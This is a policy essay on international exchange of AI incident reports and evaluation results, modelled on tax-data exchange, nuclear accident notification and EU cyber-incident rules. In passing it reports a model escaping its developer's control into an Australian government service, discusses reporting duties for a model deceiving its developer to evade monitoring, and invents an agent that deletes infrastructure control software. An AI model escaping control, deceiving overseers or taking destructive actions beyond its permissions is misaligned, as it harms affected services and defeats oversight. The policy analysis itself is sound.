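Switzerland's suspension cost Russia some tax revenue, but tax officials could in principle recover the missing records later. An AI incident warning is useless if it arrives four years late, and hostile governments may need such warnings more than friendly ones. An AI agreement could allow members to suspend sharing test results and training-run notifications for political reasons but require them to keep sending urgent incident warnings.

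## What would keep exchanged AI information confidential?

A government that sends a report abroad loses control of it once it arrives. Tax authorities manage this risk with a secrecy rule in the treaty, a security assessment that each country must pass before it receives anything, further assessments afterwards, and a procedure for handling breaches. These safeguards have worked reasonably well for bank records, though they have not prevented leaks.

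### Secrecy and use limitation

Article 22 of the tax convention requires a government to keep the information it receives as secret as information it collects under its own law. The government that sends it can also specify extra safeguards for personal data if its own law requires them. Only the people and bodies that assess, collect or enforce taxes, decide tax appeals or oversee this work may see the information, and they may use it only for those purposes, but they can disclose it in open court in a tax case.

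Any other use needs the sender's consent. If a Danish auditor finds signs of bribery in a file from Singapore, the auditor cannot give the file to anti-corruption prosecutors unless Singapore's law allows that use and its competent authority agrees. Denmark also needs Singapore's permission to pass the file to a third country.

A stricter rule applies to large companies' country-by-country reports on their profits and taxes. Tax authorities may use these reports to decide which companies to examine, but not as a substitute for a full analysis of a company's internal prices. Under OECD rules from 2015, an authority that raises a company's tax based on the report alone must give up the increase if the case goes to talks between the two governments. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), the ninth annual review of the system, covers 142 jurisdictions and has confidentiality and appropriate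 use as one of its three subjects. These reports are probably a better precedent for AI than bank records, because the information belongs to companies that would not want competitors to see it.

### Security checks before and after exchange

The Global Forum assesses each country before other countries send it anything. Under the OECD's terms of reference, the country needs a law that protects exchanged information and limits who can see and use it. It also needs a system for managing information security that follows international standards. A country with gaps may have to carry out an action plan first. Once data starts to arrive, the Forum checks the systems that hold it.

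A country must also be able to deal with a breach. The *Confidentiality and Information Security Management Toolkit*, which the Global Forum published in 2020, has separate sections on investigating breaches, imposing sanctions, and notifying the foreign authorities whose information leaked.

A country that fails the first assessment can still take part by sending data, but it receives none. Switzerland calls such countries "temporary non-reciprocal jurisdictions", according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Automatic exchange of information on financial accounts* (2025). Swiss banks still collect data on these countries' residents and file it with the Swiss tax authority, which holds it until the Global Forum confirms that the country is ready.

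Governments do withhold data from countries that fail to meet confidentiality requirements. In 2019 Switzerland received financial account data from 75 countries and sent its own to only 63, Swissinfo reported. Four of the other twelve had chosen not to receive data, and eight had not met the security and confidentiality requirements. Three of those eight, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania, had been EU members for more than a decade. In a later year Switzerland exchanged data with 101 countries but withheld its own from 14 of them on security grounds, according to the Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts*.

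In 2026 the OECD also released practical guidance for tax offices on confidentiality, information security management and cyber security (Orbitax, *OECD Tax News*). In May the Global Forum began training security officers from 25 jurisdictions (OECD, 2026). During the 15-month course, participants carry out tasks from the job, such as choosing and monitoring security controls. Tax offices have handled confidential records for generations and still need this training, so a new AI institute with a few dozen researchers would probably need it too.

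### Two breaches

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media received a large amount of data hacked from the country's National Revenue Agency. The data included records that other governments had sent under the CRS and the EU's exchange rules (OECD 2019). *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria* (Angeloni 2019) put the number of people affected at four million.

The Global Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learnt of the breach, and assembled a team of security experts to examine the agency's systems on site. Other countries no longer had to send Bulgaria anything until the experts were satisfied. Switzerland formally approved its own suspension on 20 September, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). This came in time to stop the transfer due at the end of that month.

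The suspension kept the next year's data safe but could not protect the records already in circulation. Those records covered Swiss residents with accounts in Bulgaria and Bulgarian residents with accounts in Switzerland. Bulgaria had passed its assessment before it received any of this data. The OECD conceded that no process can entirely rule out breaches.

Curaçao was among the eight partners that failed to meet the requirements in 2019. In July 2025, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit its tax office. The Curaçao Chronicle reported that officials saw no sign of stolen data and that Dutch specialists would help with the response. Curaçao then paused its exchanges. The OECD attributed the pause to a review of confidentiality arrangements, but the timing suggests that the attack prompted it.

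Other countries handled the pause differently. In November 2025 the Swiss government said it could not exchange data with one partner, probably Curaçao, because the Global Forum was investigating a possible security incident and had blocked transmission. Swiss banks had to keep collecting the data. According to RegFollower, Singapore still counted Curaçao as a participant but removed it from the list of countries whose residents its banks must report for 2025. The Swiss approach seems better for exchanging AI information, because the sender would have the reports ready if the partner fixed its systems.

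In January 2026 Curaçao's finance minister reported another possible leak to prosecutors and said an outside company would investigate, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Finance Minister files report over possible data leak at Tax Department* (2026). Later that year Switzerland relisted the island for reciprocal exchange. Outsiders cannot easily tell what Curaçao had fixed in the meantime, because the Global Forum does not publish its security assessments in detail.

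### The privacy case against the tax system

The best-known critic, Filippo Noseda, a partner at the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that the CRS collects data on millions of people who have paid their taxes, and that each copy gives hackers another target. In *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission*, Noseda (2025) asked the OECD how many countries had suffered breaches of CRS data and how many transfers it had blocked, and attached a 140-page list of attacks on tax authorities, central banks and other financial institutions. Noseda wrote that the OECD had not acknowledged any of the earlier letters.

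In August 2026, after a serious attack on the French tax system, Mishcon de Reya's *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026) called for a temporary moratorium and an independent security audit. The letter cites support from the EU's data-protection authorities. In December 2016, their joint working party asked the OECD for a meeting on ways to fight tax evasion without "disproportionate interference" in people's rights.

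Courts have given the critics only partial support. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had not violated a UBS client's right to privacy by giving the client's bank data to the United States. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let any member of the public look up who owns a company, but tax officials kept their access. In 2023 Belgium's data-protection authority ruled that sending bank data to the United States under FATCA was unlawful. A Brussels court annulled that decision, but the authority reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

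The OECD has publicly responded to confidentiality concerns by citing its system of assessments and noting that the Bulgarian hack did not involve the Common Transmission System. According to Noseda, the OECD also concluded that it has no data-protection duty of its own to account holders. A person whose records leaked would therefore have to complain to a government, possibly a foreign one.

The critics are right that the OECD should publish more about breaches. A count of suspensions would show whether the assessments work, and it would not help an attacker. The critics are less convincing about the transmission system, which Noseda calls a single entry point to the data of over 171 million accounts, because the files in it are encrypted and stay only until the recipient collects them. The hacker in Bulgaria took copies stored by the tax agency. A moratorium would also stop an exchange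 that has recovered a good deal of unpaid tax, at least in Denmark.

### Why AI information is harder to protect

Unlike a leaked bank record, which mostly harms the person it describes, a leaked evaluation could harm people who have nothing to do with it, especially if it includes the prompts that made a model carry out an attack. It may also reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer trained the model or how its safeguards work.

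The tax system also divides its data by country. Bulgaria held records on its own residents and on foreigners with Bulgarian accounts, so the hack did not affect a Swiss resident who banked only in Singapore. Because information about AI has no residence rule, every member of an exchange might hold the same file, and an attacker could target the member with the worst security.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of members that receive files. If, for illustration, each of ten members has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 100 members it is 87%. Excluding one weak member can reduce the risk more than small improvements by every other member. If nine members have a 1% chance each and the tenth has a 20% chance, the group's risk is 27%, and it falls to 9% if the tenth stops receiving files.

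AI authorities would have two advantages over tax offices. They would handle perhaps a few hundred documents a year rather than millions of bank records, so they could treat each one more carefully and record who opened it. Some of the information would also go out of date quickly. A result for a model that nobody uses any more may be harmless within a year or two, although a technique for getting past its safeguards might still work on its successor.

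### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most developed attempt to sort AI information by sensitivity. In it, Thurnherr asks what the British and American institutes should give the other members of the international network.

Before sharing useful information, an institute asks whether it could include sensitive proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance research on AI capabilities or increase national security risks. If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute does not share it with the network, though it might share it with a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, the institute decides case by case.

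| Tier | What Thurnherr places in it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Builds skill and agreement at little risk |
| Case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; evaluation results shared after a model's release | Useful, but some details could help attackers or upset developers |
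| High trust | Reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies; evaluation results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other proprietary information | A leak could expose a company's weaknesses or help rivals |

The framework protects the cooperation of developers, who can stop giving an institute access if it shares their secrets too widely. It also protects the lead of British and American companies over their competitors and the security of anything that criminals could misuse. Thurnherr weighs these interests against what the sender gains, which includes less duplicated work, more credibility abroad and a lower chance that developers move to countries with weak rules.

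The two questions are simple enough for officials to use, but they leave very little for automatic exchange. The share-by-default tier holds mostly standards, definitions and software, which governments could publish openly. Evaluation results fall into the other two tiers. Thurnherr does not classify training-run notifications, but a developer would surely regard the size and timing of an unannounced run as proprietary, which would put them in the high-trust tier. For incidents, definitions are in the first tier and reports of cyber incidents at developers are in the third, but the table omits ordinary failures such as bad medical advice.

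The middle tier also conflicts with automation, because an official has to decide each case. To automate part of it, governments would need narrower categories, and Thurnherr agrees that the present ones are too broad. Governments might, for example, always send every member a short summary of a released model's test results, but never the prompts.

A pre-release evaluation moves from the third tier to the second once the model is on the market, so a system could also hold the summary and send it on the release date without anyone having to decide again.

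The framework looks less sound when a foreign country is already in danger. One of OpenAI's models got into an Australian government service in June 2026, and a full report would have described how it escaped the company's control. Thurnherr would keep that report from the network because it describes a cyber incident at a frontier developer. But Australia is a member of the network, and its government plainly needed to know. The two questions cover only what might go wrong if the information leaks, so governments should add a third about who could be hurt if it stays secret. A sender could then tell the affected country a great deal and the other members very little.

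Thurnherr's framework worked better for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. A discovery like that clearly belongs in the high-trust tier, and the United States did tell Britain through classified channels instead of telling the whole network.

The paper was also written when both institutes relied entirely on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr notes that goodwill would matter less if governments gained the power to demand information, as the EU now has.

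### What the law would allow

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. These rules also cover information that developers of general-purpose models submit.

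The same article lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning those outside the EU. The sharing must be necessary and in line with international and trade agreements, and an arrangement with the receiving country must guarantee adequate confidentiality. This resembles the tax system, which also requires security before exchange, but there are two obstacles to automatic exchange.

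The first is "where necessary". The AI Office could argue that a standing flow of serious incident reports is necessary because nobody can tell in advance which reports another country will need. That would be harder to argue for every evaluation result. The second is "regulatory authorities". Neither the British institute nor CAISI is a regulator, so on a plain reading the AI Office could not send them confidential information under this clause, even though they are the two bodies best able to understand it. Britain could get round this by naming a regulator as its competent authority, which could then consult the institute if the EU agreed.

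California's law allows narrower sharing. The state's emergency-services office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments, so a report would have to reach them through the federal government.

Freedom-of-information laws could expose a report after it is shared, because a journalist or competitor could request it from the receiving authority. The British institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The Act has an exemption for confidential information from foreign governments, but officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which the Act does not cover. This is one reason to send the most sensitive warnings through security agencies.

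In the United States, a section of the tax code specifically protects information received under tax treaties. CAISI appears to have no equivalent law. General exemptions for classified information and trade secrets would cover many AI reports, but a foreign government would probably want the same certainty it has for tax data.

#### Could a country use a report against a foreign developer?

Tax authorities exchange account records so that the recipient can use them against the account holder. Unlike banks, which report on their customers, AI developers would mostly report on themselves. If a report to California could lead to a fine from the European Union, the developer's lawyers would make sure it contained as little as the law allowed.

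A complete ban on using reports for enforcement would solve that problem, but a regulator might then learn that a model had endangered patients in its own country and be unable to act. Officials also cannot forget what they have read, and some have a legal duty to act on breaches they know about.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1992, in a case about Spanish banks. The European Commission had passed companies' confidential information to national competition authorities. The Court held that the national authorities could not use it as evidence, but that they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation and collect evidence with their own powers.

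A rule against using exchanged reports as evidence for fines would suit AI reports fairly well. A regulator that received a report about a medical model could question the developer under its own law and base any fine on the answers. Developers would still have some reason to write cautiously, but less than if every report could be used as evidence in every member country. Countries without power over the developer could use the report only to protect their own users, for instance by telling hospitals to stop using the model.

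### Ways to share less

Governments can also reduce the damage from a leak by sending less information. They could combine reports into totals, remove the dangerous parts, or let a partner query data that stays with the sender.

#### Totals

Statistics that cover many people protect each individual's information. A figure for all Danish accounts in Singapore reveals nothing about any one account holder. But very few companies train frontier models. If authorities reported that two of five developers had a model escape its test environment, and one of the two had already announced its case, the other would have to be one of the remaining four. Any of those four that had no escape could rule itself out, leaving three.

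Totals work better for reports from hospitals, banks and other users, because there are thousands of them. They could show that a certain kind of failure is becoming more common in several countries, but they would not identify the model an authority needs to switch off.

#### Redaction

An evaluation report can often remain useful without its most dangerous details. The sender could remove the prompts, the code and the name of the vulnerable equipment, and keep the model's version, the type of test, the tools available, the number of attempts and the conclusion. A foreign authority could then decide whether to run its own test, though it could not check the original one.

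Redaction can remove much of the useful evidence from an assessment. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and Thurnherr's second question would lead to the same decision. But the company chose what to remove from a report about itself. A foreign government that reads the public version sees METR's conclusions but has to take the best evidence for them on trust.

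An authority can at least trust METR more than it would trust Anthropic alone. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR saw the company's internal review and some results of its internal monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists a version of the report with five passages that the public cannot read. After seeing confidential material, METR (2026) still found in May that the report's section on automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion, and it criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

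Authorities could copy this arrangement by having a reviewer whom both governments trust read the full file, confirm that the redactions did not change its meaning, and state how confident it was in the result. Only the sender and the reviewer would hold the full file. The reviewer would be an obvious target for spies, and its funding would have to come from somewhere other than the developers.

#### Questions without copies

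A sender could also keep the file and answer questions about it. Suppose Japan's health ministry wants to know whether anyone has reported a serious failure in the model its hospitals use. It sends the model's identifier to the American authority's system, which replies with yes or no and a level of severity. If the answer is yes, the ministry asks for the details through an ordinary request. A hacker who broke into the ministry would find a few short answers.

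A simple exchange needs only a secure database and an agreed way of identifying models. A stronger version would use confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the computer's operator cannot read. Two governments would agree on a program, the sender would load the encrypted reports, and the chip would release only the program's output. Each side could check that the chip was running the agreed program.

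*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security, mainly as protection for model weights and code, and trusted systems for sharing incident reports second. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although RAND, the research institute that published the work with them, had independent reviewers check for bias.

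This approach has weaknesses. The United States would learn from Japan's questions which models Japanese hospitals use. Someone who asked enough narrow questions could reconstruct much of the file, so the system would have to limit and log questions. A chip can prove that it ran the right program, but not that the sender loaded every report. The sender could also switch off the service during a dispute, whereas a government with its own copies would still have them.

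A database would also miss some of the most important cases, because governments could use it to look up a known model but would get no warning about a problem they had not thought to check. For urgent incidents, the sender would still have to send a short warning with the model's name and the kind of failure, and keep the rest of the file at home until a partner asked to see it.

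## Could AI incident reports be exchanged automatically?

Governments could probably start exchanging short warnings about AI incidents automatically, though not full incident reports. Several laws already require developers to report incidents, so some authorities would have information to send. But these laws define incidents differently, and a warning is of little use unless it arrives within days.

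### Who must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a power grid.

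California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, define a "critical safety incident" in the same words but set different reporting deadlines.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
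| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Authority of the country where the incident occurred; the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
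| New York, RAISE Act | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies with very large models | Science ministry | No deadline for individual incidents | In force |
| China, rules of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | No fixed number of days | In force |

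The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty for high-risk systems formally began in August 2026 as scheduled, but it applies to almost nothing until those rules start.

The amendment also created something close to automatic exchange, because authorities don't have to decide whether to share. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the AI Office, which must "promptly transmit" the information to a national authority. In the other direction, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident.

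Oddly, though, the first of these rules requires the AI Office to inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms patients in Poland, the Office must inform Ireland but has no obligation under this rule to inform Poland.

Korea's law works differently from the others. A company with a very large model must have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of its safety work to the ministry. The ministry may therefore learn about an incident from a compliance file instead of a separate notice.

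China's 2023 rules on AI-generated content require providers to remove unlawful material, correct the model where necessary, and report the matter, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report larger incidents, whether or not AI was involved.

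### How many incidents have developers reported?

California has not yet said how many AI incident reports it has received. The state's emergency-services office runs an online portal for developers and the public, but Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page gives no count of reports. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed. New York's first summary is due a year later. Both summaries will contain only anonymised totals. The EU's Code of Practice does not commit the AI Office to publishing any such totals.

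California's first total of reported incidents could easily be zero, because the law sets such a high threshold for reporting. A zero would be hard to interpret, since it might mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had failed to report incidents, or that serious incidents had fallen just below the threshold.

### Why the reports do not line up

If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, a developer that has signed the EU's Code must report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The whistleblower section of California's statute uses a broader definition that also includes thefts that cause property damage.

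Or suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and one patient dies. The EU would require a report within ten days. Neither American law would require one, because the model did not escape anyone's control and the death toll is too low. For other kinds of harm, both laws require a report only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or loss of control.

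The American laws are stricter than the EU's in one respect. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, the developer must report it even if no harm follows, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The same event would probably not qualify in the EU, where every category involves actual harm, disruption or breach.

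The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and New York's 72 hours run from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. Developers have some room to dispute when these deadlines start. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* briefing notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

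An agreement limited to events that every law covers would therefore exchange almost nothing until many people had died. It would be better for each authority to send the serious incidents reported under its own law, even though partners would then send different kinds of incidents. China would still be hard to include. A chatbot producing banned political content would count as an incident there, but a French authority would have no use for the report and might object to receiving it.

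Public databases have the same problem even without legal barriers. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database, which held 657 incidents in May 2024, with the AIAAIC Repository, which held 905. Volunteers can submit cases to both, and editors review them.

The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database had only six fields in common: an incident number, a title, a description, a date, and the names of the system's developer and deployer. Only the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed, and only the AIAAIC Repository recorded the sector and the country, which an exchange would need to route each report. Neither gave enough information to judge how serious a case was.

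The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also differed on what to include. The AIAAIC Repository listed a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures, which may not count as an incident under other definitions. Both databases depend on a few enthusiasts and on the press. Four named people had submitted about half the cases in the AI Incident Database, drawing mostly on American and European newspapers, so a failure in a Kenyan clinic would be unlikely to appear.

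### The OECD's common framework

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025, intended to make reports from different countries comparable. It has 29 fields in eight groups, including the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the model and its task. Only seven fields are mandatory, so someone who knows little about an incident can still file a report. Reports can also cover what the OECD calls hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

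The framework is voluntary, and governments have been slow to build it into law. California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice each prescribe their own list of items. The European Commission also wrote its own form for high-risk systems, although it wanted the form to be compatible with the OECD's work. It put the form out for comment in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

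The framework gives authorities shared labels but, unlike the CRS, doesn't oblige anyone to report, set a deadline or specify who should receive the report. The labels would still be useful, because an authority in Tokyo could use them to sort reports from Brussels and New York by type of harm without first reading the laws behind them.

### Why a yearly batch would not work

If authorities copied the tax timetable, a report on an incident of 10 January 2026 could arrive as late as 30 September 2027, more than twenty months later. The developer might have replaced the model twice by then. Tax offices can tolerate such delays, but AI incidents can cause irreversible harm, such as a hospital giving a patient the wrong dose.

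Sending reports in batches would also save little work, since there would be only a few dozen or a few hundred serious ones and an official could send each as it arrives.

Totals of minor failures are the exception. Governments could exchange these every three months, as EU countries already do for cyber incidents.

### How nuclear authorities warn each other

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. The radiation came from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet government had told no one abroad. That September, governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has more than 120 parties.

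The duty applies if an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and follows up with the probable cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own available around the clock.

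The convention covers only warnings, and governments settle liability under other treaties. It also doesn't cover near misses, since a reactor that almost melts down doesn't threaten neighbouring countries.

Near misses go to a separate system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have run since the early 1980s. National coordinators have submitted thousands of analyses of unusual events, with their causes and lessons. Access is mainly for regulators, operators and technical experts, so an engineer can describe a mistake without it being reported in the press. Taking part is voluntary, and some countries file far more reports than others.

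In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government has ever notified the others of the source. The convention's duty to notify may not have applied, because the amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe. But the case suggests that a government can stay silent without much consequence, even when others have physical evidence.

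AI authorities would have less evidence than that. A model that escapes from a test environment leaves traces in the developer's logs, but sensors in another country would not detect it. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on honest domestic reporting than the nuclear one does, which is a problem when developers mostly report on themselves.

### How EU countries share cyber incidents

The EU's network of national cyber-incident teams is a closer model because it handles software failures reported by companies. A 2016 directive created the network, and its members first used their joint procedures in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world within hours.

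The current law, the NIS2 Directive, requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and water to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The early warning, which can be very brief, says whether the company suspects an attack and whether the incident could affect other countries. If the incident does affect other countries, the national team or authority must inform them and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay.

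The directive uses help and penalties to reduce under-reporting. The team must reply to the company, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and offer advice if asked. Companies that fail to report can be fined, and the maximum fine for the most important operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. Under the directive, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, though the incident still might. Companies may report near misses voluntarily, and governments include these in the anonymous totals they send to the agency every three months.

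The EU has a mixed record on sharing information about cybersecurity incidents. In 2020 the European Commission found that member states did not share information systematically under the first Network and Information Security (NIS) directive, and partly for that reason it proposed a stricter one. In November 2024, a month after the deadline for adopting the new directive, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not fully putting it into national law. These countries share courts, a common market and an agency to help them, so a looser group of AI authorities should expect at least as much delay.

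The industry's view of near misses is similar to the directive's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that they belong in voluntary channels, and that a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot among trivial ones. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which would have to file the reports and so have an interest in narrow definitions of what must be reported.

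In March 2025 its members voluntarily agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says that this has led to safety improvements at member companies. Governments are not yet part of the arrangement. A model's escape from a test environment is too important to leave entirely to voluntary reporting, even if nobody is hurt, so an AI agreement should make it compulsory to report that one kind of near miss.

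### An invented incident in three countries

Suppose a Californian company's frontier model powers an agent that maintains other companies' servers. After an update, the agent starts deleting control software it has wrongly marked as unused. On Monday 1 March 2027 it stops the pumps at a Belgian water company. On Tuesday it halts the cranes at a Japanese port, and on Thursday it cuts off customers of a Kenyan electricity distributor. Each service is running again within two days, nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to about $60 million. On Friday 5 March the developer's engineers realise the three failures have the same cause.

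#### Under present law

California and New York would probably receive no report, because nobody has died or been injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent has not deceived its developer. The federal government might learn of the case if it enforces its new demand that developers report security incidents, but it would not have to tell anyone abroad.

The developer would have to report to the EU's AI Office, since its model is on sale there. If it has signed the Code, it has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, so the report would be due on Sunday 7 March. But the pumps are working again, so a careful lawyer might argue that the disruption was reversible. The incident would then count as serious harm to property, and the developer would have until 20 March.

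The Belgian water company would already have warned Belgium's cyber-incident team by Tuesday 2 March. The team must tell any other affected EU countries, but there are none, and Japan and Kenya are outside the system. The port and the electricity distributor may report an outage to their own authorities, to whom the two computer failures would look unrelated.

Japanese and Kenyan officials would therefore probably learn the cause from the developer, a journalist or a contact in Brussels. Any of these could be quick. The developer has a strong commercial reason to tell its customers and might do so within hours. But a company worried about lawsuits might describe the problem vaguely, and an authority with no other information could not correct it.

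#### Under an automatic rule

An authority would have to send a notice whenever it received a credible report that an AI system had probably caused one of four events: a death or serious injury, the disruption of an essential service, unauthorised access to someone else's computers, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Theft of a model's weights would count as an escape. The incident would not have to reach a minimum cost, and the authority would not have to wait for proof. The report could come from a developer, a user or another public body.

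**Deadline.** The authority would send the notice within 24 hours of receiving the report. The deadline has to run from receipt because an authority can't pass on a report it hasn't received, so long domestic reporting deadlines would still delay the exchange. A Californian report filed on the fifteenth day might not reach Japan until the sixteenth.

**Fields.** The notice would fit on one page. It would leave out prompts, code and anything else that could help someone repeat the failure.

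| Field | Content in the example | Do existing laws ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and version number | Notice 14 of 2027, version 1 | No |
| Contact | A named duty officer | No |
| Dates | First failure on 1 March | Yes, in the EU, California and New York |
| Model and product | Exact version of the model; name of the agent | The EU's Code asks for the model; the two states have no separate field |
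| Type of event | Essential service disrupted | In different words in each law |
| Countries known to be affected | Belgium | No separate field |
| Certainty about the cause | Suspected | The Code accepts suspected causes but has no separate field |
| Advice | Remove the agent's permission to delete files | The Code asks what authorities should do |

The two state laws require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could name the model in the description but would not have to, so an automated exchange with another country could not depend on the name being there.

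Every member would get the notice at once. The nuclear convention can limit warnings to countries that may be physically affected, because radioactive material takes time to travel and mostly reaches neighbours. But a faulty update can reach customers everywhere on the same day, and the sender rarely knows who those customers are. The full report would stay with the sender until a country asked for it. The only exception should be a notice that would reveal a weakness attackers could use before a fix existed, which the sender could share with only the affected countries for up to a week.

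**Corrections.** Each new version of a report would replace the last under the same reference number. The sender would update an open case at least every four weeks and close it with a final version within 60 days of its resolution. Developers already follow these intervals under the Code. Recipients would have to pass corrections on to everyone they had warned.

In the example, the water company's own engineers find the agent's deletions in their logs on Monday and name the agent in their warning on Tuesday. Belgium sends its notice on Wednesday 3 March. The Kenyan distributor could remove the agent's permission to delete files that evening, the day before the failure that would have cut off its customers. If the system relied only on the developer, no notice could go out until its engineers found the common cause on Friday 5 March, a day too late for Kenya. The notice could come as late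 as 8 March under the Code's two-day deadline, or 21 March under its 15-day one.

One reason to collect reports from users, as Singapore's pilot proposes, is therefore speed. The water company also has less reason than the developer to play down what happened. But the current EU form for early warnings has no question about whether AI was involved, so governments would have to add one.

Corrections would matter just as much. Suppose a Japanese hospital reads the notice and stops using a different product built on the same model. On 12 March the developer establishes that the fault lay in the agent's settings, not the model. Version 2 of the notice includes this finding, and the hospital can switch its product back on. Without a duty to correct notices, an early warning could cause harm of its own for weeks. The developer should be able to comment on a notice, since it may lose customers over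 a mere suspicion, but not to delay it.

### What could start now

The EU's AI Office is the obvious authority to send the first notices. Companies must report incidents to it, in some cases within two days, and its jurisdiction covers American models sold in Europe. It would need confidentiality arrangements with other countries' regulators, and it would have to accept that sending a routine warning is "necessary" under the AI Act. The one-page notice should make both easier, because it contains little that a company could call a trade secret.

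New York may be able to join an automatic exchange sooner than California. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the state's new office pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and does not require these to be American. California's law names only state bodies and the federal government. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but New York could probably adopt a policy of sending every report abroad, as long as the federal government did not object.

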